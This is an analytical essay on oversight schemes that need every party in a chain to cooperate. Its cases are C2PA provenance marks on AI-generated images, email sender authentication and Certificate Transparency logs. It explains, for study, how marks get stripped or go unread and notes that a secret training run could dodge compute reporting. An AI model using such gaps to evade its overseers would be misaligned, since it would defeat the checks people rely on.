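# Partial Adoption Failures in AI Oversight That Depends on Every Participant

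## How oversight that depends on every participant loses coverage

Several proposals for overseeing AI systems depend on information that passes through many organisations. A company attaches a record to something its AI system made or did, other organisations pass both on, and someone at the end reads the record and acts on it. If any organisation drops the record along the way, that person has nothing to act on. An *end-to-end mechanism* is an oversight measure that works only if every party between the source and the checker does its part.

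Marks on AI-generated images are a familiar example. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a format for a *manifest*, a list of statements about a file's origin and edits. Whoever makes the file signs the manifest cryptographically, so that anyone can later check whether somebody has altered it. In *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images*, Allen describes making a picture with DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator that attached a manifest, and then shrinking it for a website with a tool from Cloudflare, a company that stores and delivers web content for other firms. Shrinking changes the file, so Cloudflare added and signed an entry describing the change. Many pictures then go through more steps. Someone uploads the image to a social media platform, the platform reads the manifest and adds a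 label, and another user sees the label.

In this chain, OpenAI is the *originator*, the party that creates the information. Cloudflare is an *intermediary*, which carries, hosts or transforms the image between originator and verifier. The platform is the *verifier*, which reads the information and acts on it, and it is also an intermediary for anyone who later downloads the image. Each signed entry is an *attestation*, one party's signed statement of what it knows about an item's origin. A *holdout* is a party that does not take part, whether it refuses, is unable to, or has never heard of the scheme. *Coverage* is the share of relevant items for which usable information reaches a verifier. The *coverage gap* is the remaining share, including items whose information was lost on the way.

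Four AI mechanisms have this shape:

- Marks and provenance data on AI-generated content let platforms and viewers learn that a machine made an image, a video or a text.
- Action records let investigators reconstruct what an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, did across several companies' systems.
- Evaluation reports carry the results of tests on a model from the testers to the regulators and customers who decide about its use.
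- With compute reports, chip owners, cloud companies and developers inform a government about who is using large amounts of computing power.

### How a link fails

Some AI-generated files never carry a machine-readable signal that AI made them. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools in September 2026 and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals when they were generated. The other two, from a tool called Luma, had only a visible watermark, which software looking for standard signals will miss. A person who runs a model on their own computer may add no mark at all.

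In other cases an intermediary removes the information in transit, either deliberately or as a side effect of ordinary processing. This is called *stripping*. A screenshot copies the picture but not the manifest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists re-encoding and "most upload paths" as causes. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still find.

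A verifier can also receive a mark and be unable to read it. This happens mainly with invisible watermarks, which sit in the pixels and need a matching decoder. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) classifies watermarks by who can decode them. Private watermarks can be read only by a small group, such as one company's employees, restricted ones by parties the company licenses, and public ones by anyone. Google, for instance, puts its SynthID watermark into all its AI-generated images, as *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes, and offers a public detector. A platform that receives an image with another firm's private watermark can't read the mark, so for that platform the image is effectively unmarked.

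Finally, a verifier may read the mark and do nothing useful with it. Instagram and YouTube show some of their AI labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away from the picture. (In an earlier test by The Washington Post, the only one of eight platforms to disclose a marked AI video did so in the description.)

It is often hard to tell from outside whether a verifier cannot read a mark or ignores it. TikTok and YouTube both list C2PA metadata among their detection methods, but neither labelled the OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded, although OpenAI's files carried C2PA data that a free public tool could verify. An auditor who sees only the finished post cannot tell whether the platforms' software failed to parse the data or parsed it and a later rule suppressed the label.

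The reasons participants fail also matter, because they respond to different pressures. Before Cloudflare could sign its changes, it had to obtain a suitable certificate and join the list of signers that checking tools trust. A resizing company that lacks either is unable to take part, even if it wants to. Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials* explains that each customer has to switch the feature on, so a website owner who uses the tool but never opens the settings page is indifferent or unaware. An AI company that leaves marks off because its customers prefer unmarked pictures is refusing. A fine might change the AI company's mind, but it would not give the resizing company a certificate. From January 2027, according to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to retain provenance data "to the extent technically feasible", which excuses inability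 but not refusal or indifference.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a chain has n links, and each takes part with probability p, independently of the others. The information reaches the end only if every link takes part, so coverage is p^n. If each link takes part 90% of the time, coverage is 59% with five links and 35% with ten. For five links to reach 90% coverage, each would have to take part about 98% of the time.

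If the rates differ, coverage is their product, so it cannot exceed the lowest rate. If four links are at 100% and one is at 30%, coverage is 30%. An improvement of the same number of percentage points therefore raises coverage most at the link with the lowest rate. Raising a link from 50% to 60% increases coverage by a fifth, while raising another from 90% to 100% increases it by a ninth.

Real links are not independent, partly because a few firms are part of many chains. About 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's services, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials*. Only some of those sites use its image tool, but a change to that tool affects many chains at once. One firm may also be responsible for several links in the same chain. A platform that runs its own image generator can recognise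 the output without anyone else's help. The results partly support this, because Instagram labelled the image from Meta's own AI tool, while X did not.

Coverage can vary widely depending on whether the links fail on the same items. With five links at 90%, it is 90% if they all fail on the same items, but only 50% if each fails on a different tenth. The 59% figure assumes that the links fail independently, so it is better to measure coverage at the end of the chain than to infer it from how many companies have signed up.

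Counting the organisations that take part can overstate coverage, and counting items instead avoids this. Suppose nine platforms each receive 2% of all uploads and a tenth receives the other 82%. If the nine small platforms keep marks and the large one strips them, 90% of platforms take part but only 18% of uploads are covered.

Counting items still gives a forged war scene the same weight as a picture of a cartoon cat. Suppose 990 of 1,000 AI images are harmless and 95% of those arrive with their marks, while the other ten are dangerous forgeries that arrive with none. Coverage is 94%, but it falls to 47% if a regulator counts each forgery as heavily as a hundred harmless images. Any choice of weight is arbitrary, including equal weight. A similar gap appears in practice. The four platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads by Rijsbosch and colleagues but only 33% of the deepfakes the team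 found among posts on subjects such as war and floods. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some of those deepfakes may have come from tools that add no marks.

### What a missing mark tells a verifier

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". A missing manifest provides almost no evidence when coverage is low, but it provides more as coverage rises.

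Suppose a platform receives 1,000 items, of which AI tools made 400. Only AI items carry marks, and nobody forges one. Before the platform checks for a mark, each item has a 40% chance of being AI-made. If half the marks arrive, 200 items have marks. The other 800 include 200 AI items, so an unmarked item is AI-made with probability 25%. If 95% of the marks arrive, only 20 of the 620 unmarked items are AI-made, and the probability falls to about 3%. In general, if a is the share of AI items and c is coverage, an unmarked item is AI-made with probability a(1 − c)/(1 − ac).

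| Marks that arrive | Chance that an unmarked item is AI-made, if 400 of 1,000 are | The same, if 800 of 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 59% (five links at 90%) | 21% | 62% |
| 80% | 12% | 44% |
| 95% | 3% | 17% |

The right-hand column is a reason to be cautious about any fixed coverage target. As AI content becomes more common, unmarked content is more likely to be AI-made, even if coverage stays the same.

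These figures also assume that marks go missing at random, but people with something to hide will avoid the marks. Suppose 20 of the 400 AI items are attempts at fraud, and those are the 20 that arrive without marks. Coverage is still 95%, and an unmarked item is still AI-made only 3% of the time, but checking for marks would miss every fraudulent item.

A verifier can accept an item that has no mark, which is called *failing open*, or refuse it, which is called *failing closed*. In the example above, failing closed would be absurd even at 95% coverage, because 600 of the 620 refused items would be human work that would never carry a mark. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) argue in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that to deter people from removing signed metadata, a verifier would have to treat its absence as suspicious, which makes sense only if honest, human-made items carry metadata too.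 A scheme for marking AI images would therefore have to cover all images, and it would also depend on cameras and editing programs. Any photographer whose equipment didn't support the scheme would then come under suspicion.

People tend to infer more from a missing label than they should. When only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the others more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect from AI labels by surveying 1,354 people, who judged news posts with images. The labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images but increased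 belief in false claims that came with human-made images. The human-made images were correctly unlabelled, but participants mistakenly treated a label about origin as a judgment about truth. The same mistake could lead people to believe false claims that come with AI images that have lost their marks.

### Who pays and who benefits

Most of the benefit of keeping a mark goes to someone other than the company that keeps it. Cloudflare had to obtain a certificate and build the signing software, but the benefit goes to photographers, who get credit for their work, and viewers, who learn where a picture came from. A platform may even lose engagement by taking part. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which engagement fell for posts with AI labels.

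Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are especially likely to fail when the party guarding them does not suffer from the failure. Their example is card fraud. American banks generally had to refund disputed transactions unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and leave the customer with the loss. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff grew careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

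Economists study a version of this problem as public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed. In the textbook case, the amount of the good is the sum of what people contribute, and each person is tempted to leave contributing to others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount is sometimes the smallest contribution instead. For example, if each resident of a low island builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast, the sea comes in at the lowest point, so any one resident can leave the whole island unprotected.

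Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule reduces the usual shortfall. People can skimp on a shared wall and rely on their neighbours' work, but if they skimp on their own dyke, they flood their own house. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least under this rule.

Trust remains a difficulty. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a simple two-player game in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives 2 if both contribute. Each player therefore gains 1 if both contribute, while a lone contributor loses 1. If neither contributes, both stay at zero. Both contributing is stable, but so is neither contributing, because a player who contributes alone is worse off. Contributing is worthwhile only if the other player is at least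 50% likely to contribute. With five players and the same payoffs, all four others must be at least 50% likely to contribute together, which requires a probability of about 84% for each if they decide independently. The p^n problem therefore also affects the decision to join.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models parties that differ in their benefits and costs. Each party i chooses an effort x_i at a cost of c_i per unit and gains v_i if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), which rises with the group's effective effort F, so party i's expected payoff is P(F)v_i − c_i x_i. Each party prefers the level of F at which the benefit of a little more reliability equals the cost of the extra effort. That level is higher for a party with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, v_i/c_i.

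If F is the sum of efforts, the party with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the others free-ride. If F is the minimum, any effort above that of the party with the lowest ratio is wasted, so that party sets the reliability of the whole system. Varian finds that when the parties are identical, this voluntary outcome is also the best one for the group. But when taking part is more burdensome for some parties than for others, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome.

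The encouraging results depend on the parties having similar stakes, and in the image chain they do not. A newspaper may care a lot about the provenance of its photographs, while a company that compresses images for online shops has almost no reason to care. In Varian's model, the compression company determines what happens to any photograph that passes through both. If its interest is close to zero, the newspaper gains little from its own effort and may reasonably give up too.

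Brooks's objection to the island story also applies here. A worried resident can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. This costs more than a shared sea wall, but it works whatever the neighbour does. A platform that labels the output of its own AI tools is in a similar position, so a chain is a weakest-link system only for items that have to leave one party's territory.

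Whether the weakest link matters depends on the question. Anderson and Moore compare a besieged city, where the laziest family on the wall decides the outcome, with a war of attrition, where the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Determining whether a particular image is AI-made is like the siege, because a single failure anywhere in that image's chain leaves the question unanswered. Estimating how much of a platform's content is AI-made is closer to the war of attrition. Susser and colleagues recommend watermarks mainly for this second purpose, which they compare to testing a town's wastewater for disease instead of testing each resident. If a platform counts 200 marks and knows that half of all marks arrive, it can estimate that there are 400 AI items without identifying the other 200. The estimate requires a known arrival rate and excludes items from companies that never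 mark anything.

Other AI oversight mechanisms also differ in whether they can tolerate missing participants. Reconstructing an accident that involved several AI agents may require the logs of every agent involved. An estimate of how much computing power a country's AI companies use can tolerate a few missing reports, but a search for one secret training run cannot, because whoever wants to hide the run will look for a computing provider that does not report.

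## Email sender authentication

The protocol that carries email has no built-in way to check who sent a message. Anyone who runs a mail server can put any address on the "From" line, just as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Since the early 2000s, mail operators have added three checks to address this problem. A message often passes through several organisations' servers, so the checks depend on what each organisation does. Researchers now have years of measurements showing where the checks work and fail.

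### The three checks

An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the one on the From line. Mail servers report failed deliveries to the other, the return address. The two can differ for innocent reasons, for example when a shop hires a mailing company that collects the failure notices itself.

The *Sender Policy Framework* (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the server that delivered the message is on it.

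With *DomainKeys Identified Mail* (DKIM), the sending server signs the message body and some of the headers, such as the subject line. The receiver verifies the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes. Verification fails if anyone changes the signed text in transit.

As Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) explain in *Forward Pass*, neither SPF nor DKIM checks the address on the From line. A fraudster can pass both with their own domain while the reader sees a bank's address. *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance* (DMARC) addresses this by requiring a message to pass SPF or DKIM with a domain that matches the one on the From line. That domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. *None* means deliver as usual, *quarantine* means treat as suspicious (usually by sending to the spam folder), and *reject* means refuse.

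A pass means only that the domain's owner authorised its use, as Herr and Levine (2026) specify in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard. A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like a bank's can still pass.

Suppose Alice writes from a Yahoo address to Bob, who uses Gmail. If Yahoo's server delivers the message straight to Gmail, both checks pass, and the domain each one verifies matches the From line.

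Now suppose Alice writes to an address that Bob's old university gave him, and the university forwards his mail to Gmail. Gmail receives the message from the university's server, which isn't on Yahoo's list, so SPF fails. The university can avoid this by substituting its own return address. SPF then passes, but for the university's domain, which doesn't match Alice's address. DKIM usually survives because the signature doesn't depend on the route, and one matching check is enough. But Levine (2023) notes in *Mailing lists and mail forwarders vs. DMARC* that some forwarding systems tidy the spacing of headers, which can break a signature.

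Suppose Alice posts to a mailing list that Bob subscribes to. The list server puts its own return address on the message so that it can collect bounces, adds the list's name to the subject line, and adds a footer explaining how to unsubscribe. SPF then passes for the list's domain instead of Alice's, and DKIM fails because the server changed the text.

| Alice's message to Bob | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
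|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly | Passes for Yahoo | Passes for Yahoo | Pass |
| Forwarded unchanged | Fails | Passes for Yahoo | Pass |
| Forwarded with a new return address | Passes for the university, so no match | Passes for Yahoo | Pass |
| Sent through a list that adds a footer | Passes for the list, so no match | Fails | Fail |

A message can pass DMARC even if it fails either SPF or DKIM, as long as it passes the other. If each check failed independently on 10% of honest messages, only 1% would fail both. But the failures aren't independent, because an ordinary mailing list breaks both checks on the same message. A legitimate post sent through the list then looks much like a forgery to the receiving server.

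### Yahoo's reject policy

In spring 2014, attackers posing as acquaintances with Yahoo accounts sent phishing messages to millions of people. According to *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015), the attackers had secretly collected data on who knew whom, which made the messages very effective. In early April, Yahoo responded by publishing a DMARC policy of reject.

Levine, an email engineer who later co-edited the current standard, noticed the problem through his church's mailing list. A subscriber posted from her Yahoo account, and Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself refused the list's copies. He described the problem on 7 April 2014 in a post titled *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's*. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, develops internet standards, including those for email.) He wrote that most posts on legitimate lists failed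 DMARC through no fault of the lists.

People lost subscriptions as well as posts, because list software treats repeated bounces as a sign that an address no longer works and eventually unsubscribes it. Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) describes a case like Alice and Bob's, in which Gmail rejects the post as Yahoo asked, the list server counts the bounce, and Bob loses his subscription. Bob, who may never have had a Yahoo account, would have been better off with a provider that ignored DMARC, since it would have kept delivering the posts.

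The verifiers did what the originator had asked, and the resulting problems fell on intermediaries and their subscribers. In the image chain of the previous section, a company that preserves a mark does work that benefits others. Yahoo had the opposite incentive, since it could reduce abuse of its own domain while others dealt with most of the breakage.

Yahoo defended its policy by arguing that a mailing list shouldn't alter a message and still leave the author's address on it. Virus Bulletin had a lot of sympathy for the list operators, whose software had worked that way for decades, but guessed that Yahoo had too few users on mailing lists to outweigh the abuse. Yahoo kept the policy and announced in October 2015 that it would extend it to more of its domains.

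The same policy causes much less trouble for a bank. A bank sends most of its mail directly to customers, so a message that carries its name and fails DMARC is probably a forgery. A failing message from a consumer service like Yahoo may well be a mailing list post. Herr and Levine now advise against publishing a reject policy for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. They also forbid receivers to reject a message solely because of the sender's policy. A receiver with no other evidence should quarantine the message instead.

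They don't expect this to help much. They write that few receivers make allowances for mail that arrives through lists, and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that."

The mailing lists changed instead. The most common workaround is to replace the author's address on the From line with the list's own, so that SPF and DKIM both match. Levine describes the drawbacks of this and other workarounds. Replacing the address makes it harder to tell who wrote a message, and on some lists impossible unless the author signs it. If the list puts the author's address in the reply field, replies go to the author privately by default, which is rarely what subscribers want. Some lists encode the author's address inside a temporary one, but those addresses end up in people's address books, and the operator needs control over the mail system. Other lists wrap the original message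 inside a new one, which web mail handles badly.

Replacing the From line gets the mail delivered but defeats much of DMARC's purpose. The receiver can now verify that the message came from the list, but to know whether Alice wrote it, the receiver has to rely on whatever the list checked when the message arrived.

### Exceptions for forwarded mail

The Yahoo episode shows the harm from enforcing the checks strictly. Receivers can avoid some of that harm by being more lenient with forwarded mail, but forgers can exploit the same leniency.

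For *Forward Pass*, Liu and colleagues studied 16 email providers and four mailing list services. They set up forwarding accounts at all 20 and receiving accounts at the 16 providers. They sent legitimate and forged messages through every pairing of forwarding and receiving accounts, using three domains of their own that differed only in their DMARC policy. For each message, they recorded whether it reached the inbox, went to spam or bounced, and whether the reader saw a warning. The forged messages went only to the team's own accounts.

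The providers forwarded mail in different ways because no standard covers forwarding. Seven left the return address unchanged, seven substituted their own, and two copied the From address into the return address.

Several of the weaknesses came from assumptions that are reasonable for direct mail:

- Ten providers let users forward mail to any address without checking that its owner agreed, on the assumption that people forward only to accounts they control.
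- Gmail, Outlook and Mail.ru relaxed their checks for some mail forwarded by large providers, on the assumption that those providers would already have stopped forgeries.
- Five providers put messages in the spam folder when the sender's policy was reject, on the assumption that this made them harmless.
- All the providers let users override at least some DMARC failures, on the assumption that a user who does so puts only their own account at risk.

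In the last of these, a user who accepts a forged message into their own inbox mainly puts themselves at risk, but if their account then forwards it, the next receiver may treat it as mail from a reputable provider. By combining such weaknesses, the researchers got forged messages into inboxes without a warning. They could impersonate tens of thousands of popular domains, including those of US government departments, and some combinations worked whatever the domain's DMARC policy was.

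The people who receive forged mail can't fix most of these weaknesses. A forwarding provider that verifies destination addresses adds a step for its own customers but mostly protects people who use other providers. Liu and colleagues describe this as misaligned incentives. Anderson and Moore make a similar point about systems whose guardians don't suffer when the systems fail.

Incentives weren't decisive. After the team reported the problems, Gmail and Hushmail fixed them, Zoho patched its software and paid a reward, and Microsoft and iCloud fixed some of them. Mail2World tried spam filtering but was still vulnerable at the time of publication, and Runbox didn't consider the issues vulnerabilities. I wouldn't treat this as a general solution, because it took a large research project to find the weaknesses and tell each company about them.

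### ARC and DKIM2

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) is an experimental specification that was meant to get legitimate forwarded mail accepted without blanket exceptions. Under ARC, each forwarder records the results of its checks on the arriving message and signs that record. When Alice posts to the list, the list server records that her message passed DMARC, adds the footer, and signs both the record and the changed message. The message now fails DMARC at Gmail, but Gmail can read the list's signed record that it passed on arrival.

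Gmail still has to decide whether to believe the list. A dishonest server can sign a false record, and a valid signature proves only who signed it. With ARC, an email provider therefore has to judge which forwarders to trust rather than whether Alice's message is genuine. A large provider can use its existing data on senders' reputations, but a small one sees too little mail to judge thousands of forwarders.

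In *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, Adams and Levine (2026) report that even the early adopters never built such reputation systems on a large scale. They kept lists of approved forwarders instead. That works between organisations that know each other, but a small mailing list that nobody has approved gains nothing by signing. ARC also has no way to record what a forwarder changed, so a receiver can't distinguish an added footer from a rewritten message.

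Many mail systems, including Gmail and Outlook, add ARC records, but in 2023 Levine knew of none that came with a default list of trusted forwarders. Counting the systems that add these records would therefore greatly overstate how much mail ARC helps.

Adams and Levine propose that the IETF reclassify ARC as "Historic" and that operators stop relying on it between organisations. The working group set a target of 30 November 2026 for requesting approval (IETF, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*). Members were still debating the idea in late July (IETF mailing list archive, 2026). The specification's official status is experimental.

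*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that on 20 May 2026 the IETF published a revised version of DMARC in three documents and put the protocol on its standards track. This was twelve years after Yahoo's policy made DMARC a practical concern for every mailing list.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), proposes a successor to DKIM that is meant to solve the footer problem more directly. Each server that forwards a message adds a signature recording where the message came from and where it is going next. A server that changes the text also attaches a "recipe" for undoing the change. Gmail could use the recipe to remove the list's footer, recover Alice's original text and check her signature itself, instead of relying on the list's report of what had arrived.

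Gmail would still have to judge whether the change was acceptable, because a malicious list could replace the entire body with spam and accurately describe how to restore the original. Levine raised this objection to an earlier proposal for reversible changes. DKIM2 would at least let a receiver see what changed and who changed it. The list must also support DKIM2, because an old list server that adds a footer without a recipe for undoing it would break the original signature, as it does now.

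DKIM2 is still a draft. The latest version is dated 1 November 2026, and its authors work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026) reports that no mailbox provider had deployed DKIM2 as of August.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

While the forwarding problem remained unsolved, the large mailbox providers made progress on direct mail. They are *gatekeepers*, parties whose acceptance others need and who can therefore make participation a condition. A shop that wants to reach its customers can't easily do without Gmail. (Web browsers have similar power over the companies that issue website certificates.)

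Google had already begun to require some form of authentication on mail to Gmail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%. Google and Yahoo then announced stricter rules for bulk senders, which took effect in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies them to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe.

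Google enforced its sender requirements gradually. It first returned temporary errors, which delay a message and alert the sender while leaving time to fix the problem. It began rejecting some non-compliant mail in April 2024 and stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* gives Google's figures for 2024: 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, a 65% reduction, and 50% more bulk senders following best security practices. If the first two figures describe the same drop, the annual total of unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to about 143 billion.

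These are Google's own numbers, and Valimail sells DMARC services. The numbers don't measure fraud. The fall could reflect honest companies starting to sign their mail, spammers giving up, and spammers learning to authenticate their own domains. Still, a change of this size soon after the rules took effect is good evidence that they reduced unauthenticated mail.

Higher coverage also makes a missing signature more informative, as in the arithmetic of the previous section. When many honest companies send unauthenticated mail, Gmail can't refuse it without blocking messages its users want. Once most of those companies authenticate, refusing the rest blocks far fewer of these messages. This may be why Google could wait until late 2025 to tighten enforcement, and why there was no outcry like the one in 2014.

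### Domains that publish a policy of none

A company can satisfy the large email providers while publishing a DMARC policy of "none", which means it does not ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that forge its domain and fail DMARC. Valimail thinks many companies publish this policy because it "checks the box" for getting their mail delivered.

Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, published by the Internet Society, finds that among the top million domains, over half of those with a DMARC record use a policy of none. Companies that sell email security products report similar shares from larger samples. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) finds that 52.1% of the top 1.8 million domains had a valid record, up from 29.1% in 2023. But 29.2% of all the domains used a policy of none and only 22.9% used quarantine or reject, so 56%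 of the domains with a record didn't enforce it.

DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million domains and finds much lower adoption. Of these domains, 30.4% publish a DMARC record and 12.8% enforce one, so 58% of the records are not enforced. The adoption rate depends heavily on which domains a study includes, but the share of records with a policy of "none" barely changes.

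All of these studies count domains, not messages, so they can't show what share of mail, or of attempted forgeries, an enforced policy covers.

A policy of none is not always a failure. Some domain owners fear losing forwarded mail, and a university whose staff post to mailing lists would be following the standard's advice if it avoided reject, although it could still choose quarantine. Some receivers also act on mail that fails DMARC even when the policy is none. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Outlook normally quarantined such mail when it was sent directly, and Gmail delivered it with a warning.

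A policy of none is also the recommended way to start, because of DMARC's *aggregate reports*. A domain owner can publish an address for reports, and participating receivers send regular summaries of the mail they received in the domain's name. The summaries list the servers that sent the mail, how many messages came from each, and whether they passed the checks.

A charity that asks for these reports before it enforces anything may find that its donation receipts fail because the company that sends them signs with its own domain. Under a reject policy, donors might never have received them. The charity can have the company sign with the charity's domain instead, then check the reports to confirm that the failures have stopped. For domains with ordinary users that want to move to reject, Herr and Levine recommend at least a month at none, then an equally long period at quarantine, and comparing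 the results before moving to reject.

A domain owner who publishes a DMARC policy of "none" but never reads the reports benefits little from it. The reports are also incomplete, because receivers don't have to send them, and messages that a server refuses early because of SPF never appear in them. Some entries are hard to interpret. Plain forwarding is often recognisable because SPF fails while DKIM passes, but messages from a mailing list that adds a footer can fail both checks, as forged messages would. The owner has to recognise the list's server to know that the messages are real.

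## Public logging of website certificates

Fraudsters can impersonate websites as well as email senders. When a customer types a bank's address into a browser, the browser needs evidence that the server answering belongs to the bank. The server provides a *certificate*, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a domain. Organisations called *certificate authorities* sign these statements after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Makers of browsers and operating systems each keep a *root store*, a list of the authorities they trust. If no authority on the list vouches for a site, the browser shows a full-page warning.

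Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain, and APNIC's *Whose certificate is it anyway?* (2023) reports hundreds of trusted root certificates. A bank that chooses a careful authority can still be harmed by the mistakes of one it has never dealt with. An attacker who obtains a false certificate for the bank, and can intercept a customer's traffic, can pose as the bank without triggering a warning.

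In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates (Cloudflare, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). One was for Google's domains, and *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) reports that attackers used it against internet users in Iran. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, but any other authority could have failed in the same way.

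*Certificate Transparency*, first standardised in 2013, is meant to expose false certificates quickly. It makes certificates public so that a domain's owner can find any they didn't request, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false one.

### How the logs work

Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, describes the usual sequence. For a bank, it goes like this:

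1. The bank asks an authority for a certificate. The authority writes a *precertificate* with the same details and submits it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, a receipt in which the log's operator commits to publishing the entry.
3. The authority puts these timestamps inside the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the bank.
4. When a customer visits the bank's site, the browser checks that the certificate has timestamps from enough logs that it recognises. If it doesn't, the browser refuses to load the page.
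5. The bank, or a monitoring service that it uses, reads the logs and looks for certificates that name its domain. If it finds one it didn't request, it can ask the authority to revoke it.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. The software computes a *hash* of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single top hash remains, which the operator signs. Changing an old entry would change the top hash, so anyone who kept an earlier signed hash can ask for proof that the current log contains everything the earlier one did. These proofs are short. Showing that a particular certificate is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

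The browser checks that someone has logged the certificate, but it can't check whether the bank asked for it. The bank can, but only if it looks at the log.

### Why most websites had nothing to do

A site owner who has never heard of Certificate Transparency can comply by obtaining a certificate from an authority that embeds timestamps. The web server already sends the certificate to every visitor, so visitors receive the timestamps too. The authority's signature covers the timestamps, so removing them would invalidate the certificate. An AI-generated image, by contrast, still displays normally after losing its manifest.

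Servers can also send timestamps separately while setting up a connection. This helps sites whose authority doesn't support logging, and lets any site replace a timestamp without waiting for a new certificate. In early 2018, 48% of the timestamps that Chrome received came this way, mostly from a few large organisations. Nearly all the rest were inside certificates. A third route, a signed message confirming that a certificate is still valid, was so rare that Chrome stopped accepting timestamps sent this way in version 148, released in May 2026. *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) puts its use at well under one in ten million connections.

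Stark and colleagues contrast this with HTTP Public Key Pinning, an earlier defence against false certificates. With pinning, each site had to tell browsers which keys to accept for it. Site owners found this hard to do correctly, few adopted it, and Chrome decided to drop it.

Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, including researchers and search engine crawlers. A public website shows its certificate to every visitor, so a crawler can log it even if the authority that issued it refuses to. Crawlers can't replace the browser's check, however, because an attacker can show a false certificate to the intended victims and hide it from crawlers.

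### Chrome's staged enforcement

If Chrome had required timestamps from every site in 2013, almost every secure website would have stopped working in the browser. Google introduced the requirement in stages instead.

| Start | Certificates covered | What happened if they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Extended-validation certificates | Chrome hid the company's name |
| 2016 | New certificates from Symantec, an authority with past failures | Chrome blocked the connection |
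| September 2017 | Certificates of sites that opted in | Chrome blocked the connection |
| Late July 2018 | All certificates issued after 30 April 2018 | Chrome blocked the connection |

*Extended-validation* certificates involve extra checks on the organisation behind a site, and Chrome displayed that organisation's name next to the address. Under a new Google rule, Chrome stopped displaying the name if the certificate didn't have enough timestamps, but the site still worked. Google announced the rule in September 2013, but most authorities began embedding timestamps only in the month before the January 2015 deadline.

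Existing certificates were harder to handle because their owners would have had to replace them. Google compiled a whitelist of extended-validation certificates that were already in the logs but had no embedded timestamps. At first, this whitelist preserved the company name on more than 70% of connections that used extended-validation certificates. A year later it still accounted for about 7%, and Google removed it in June 2017. The share of these connections that lost the name never exceeded 4%.

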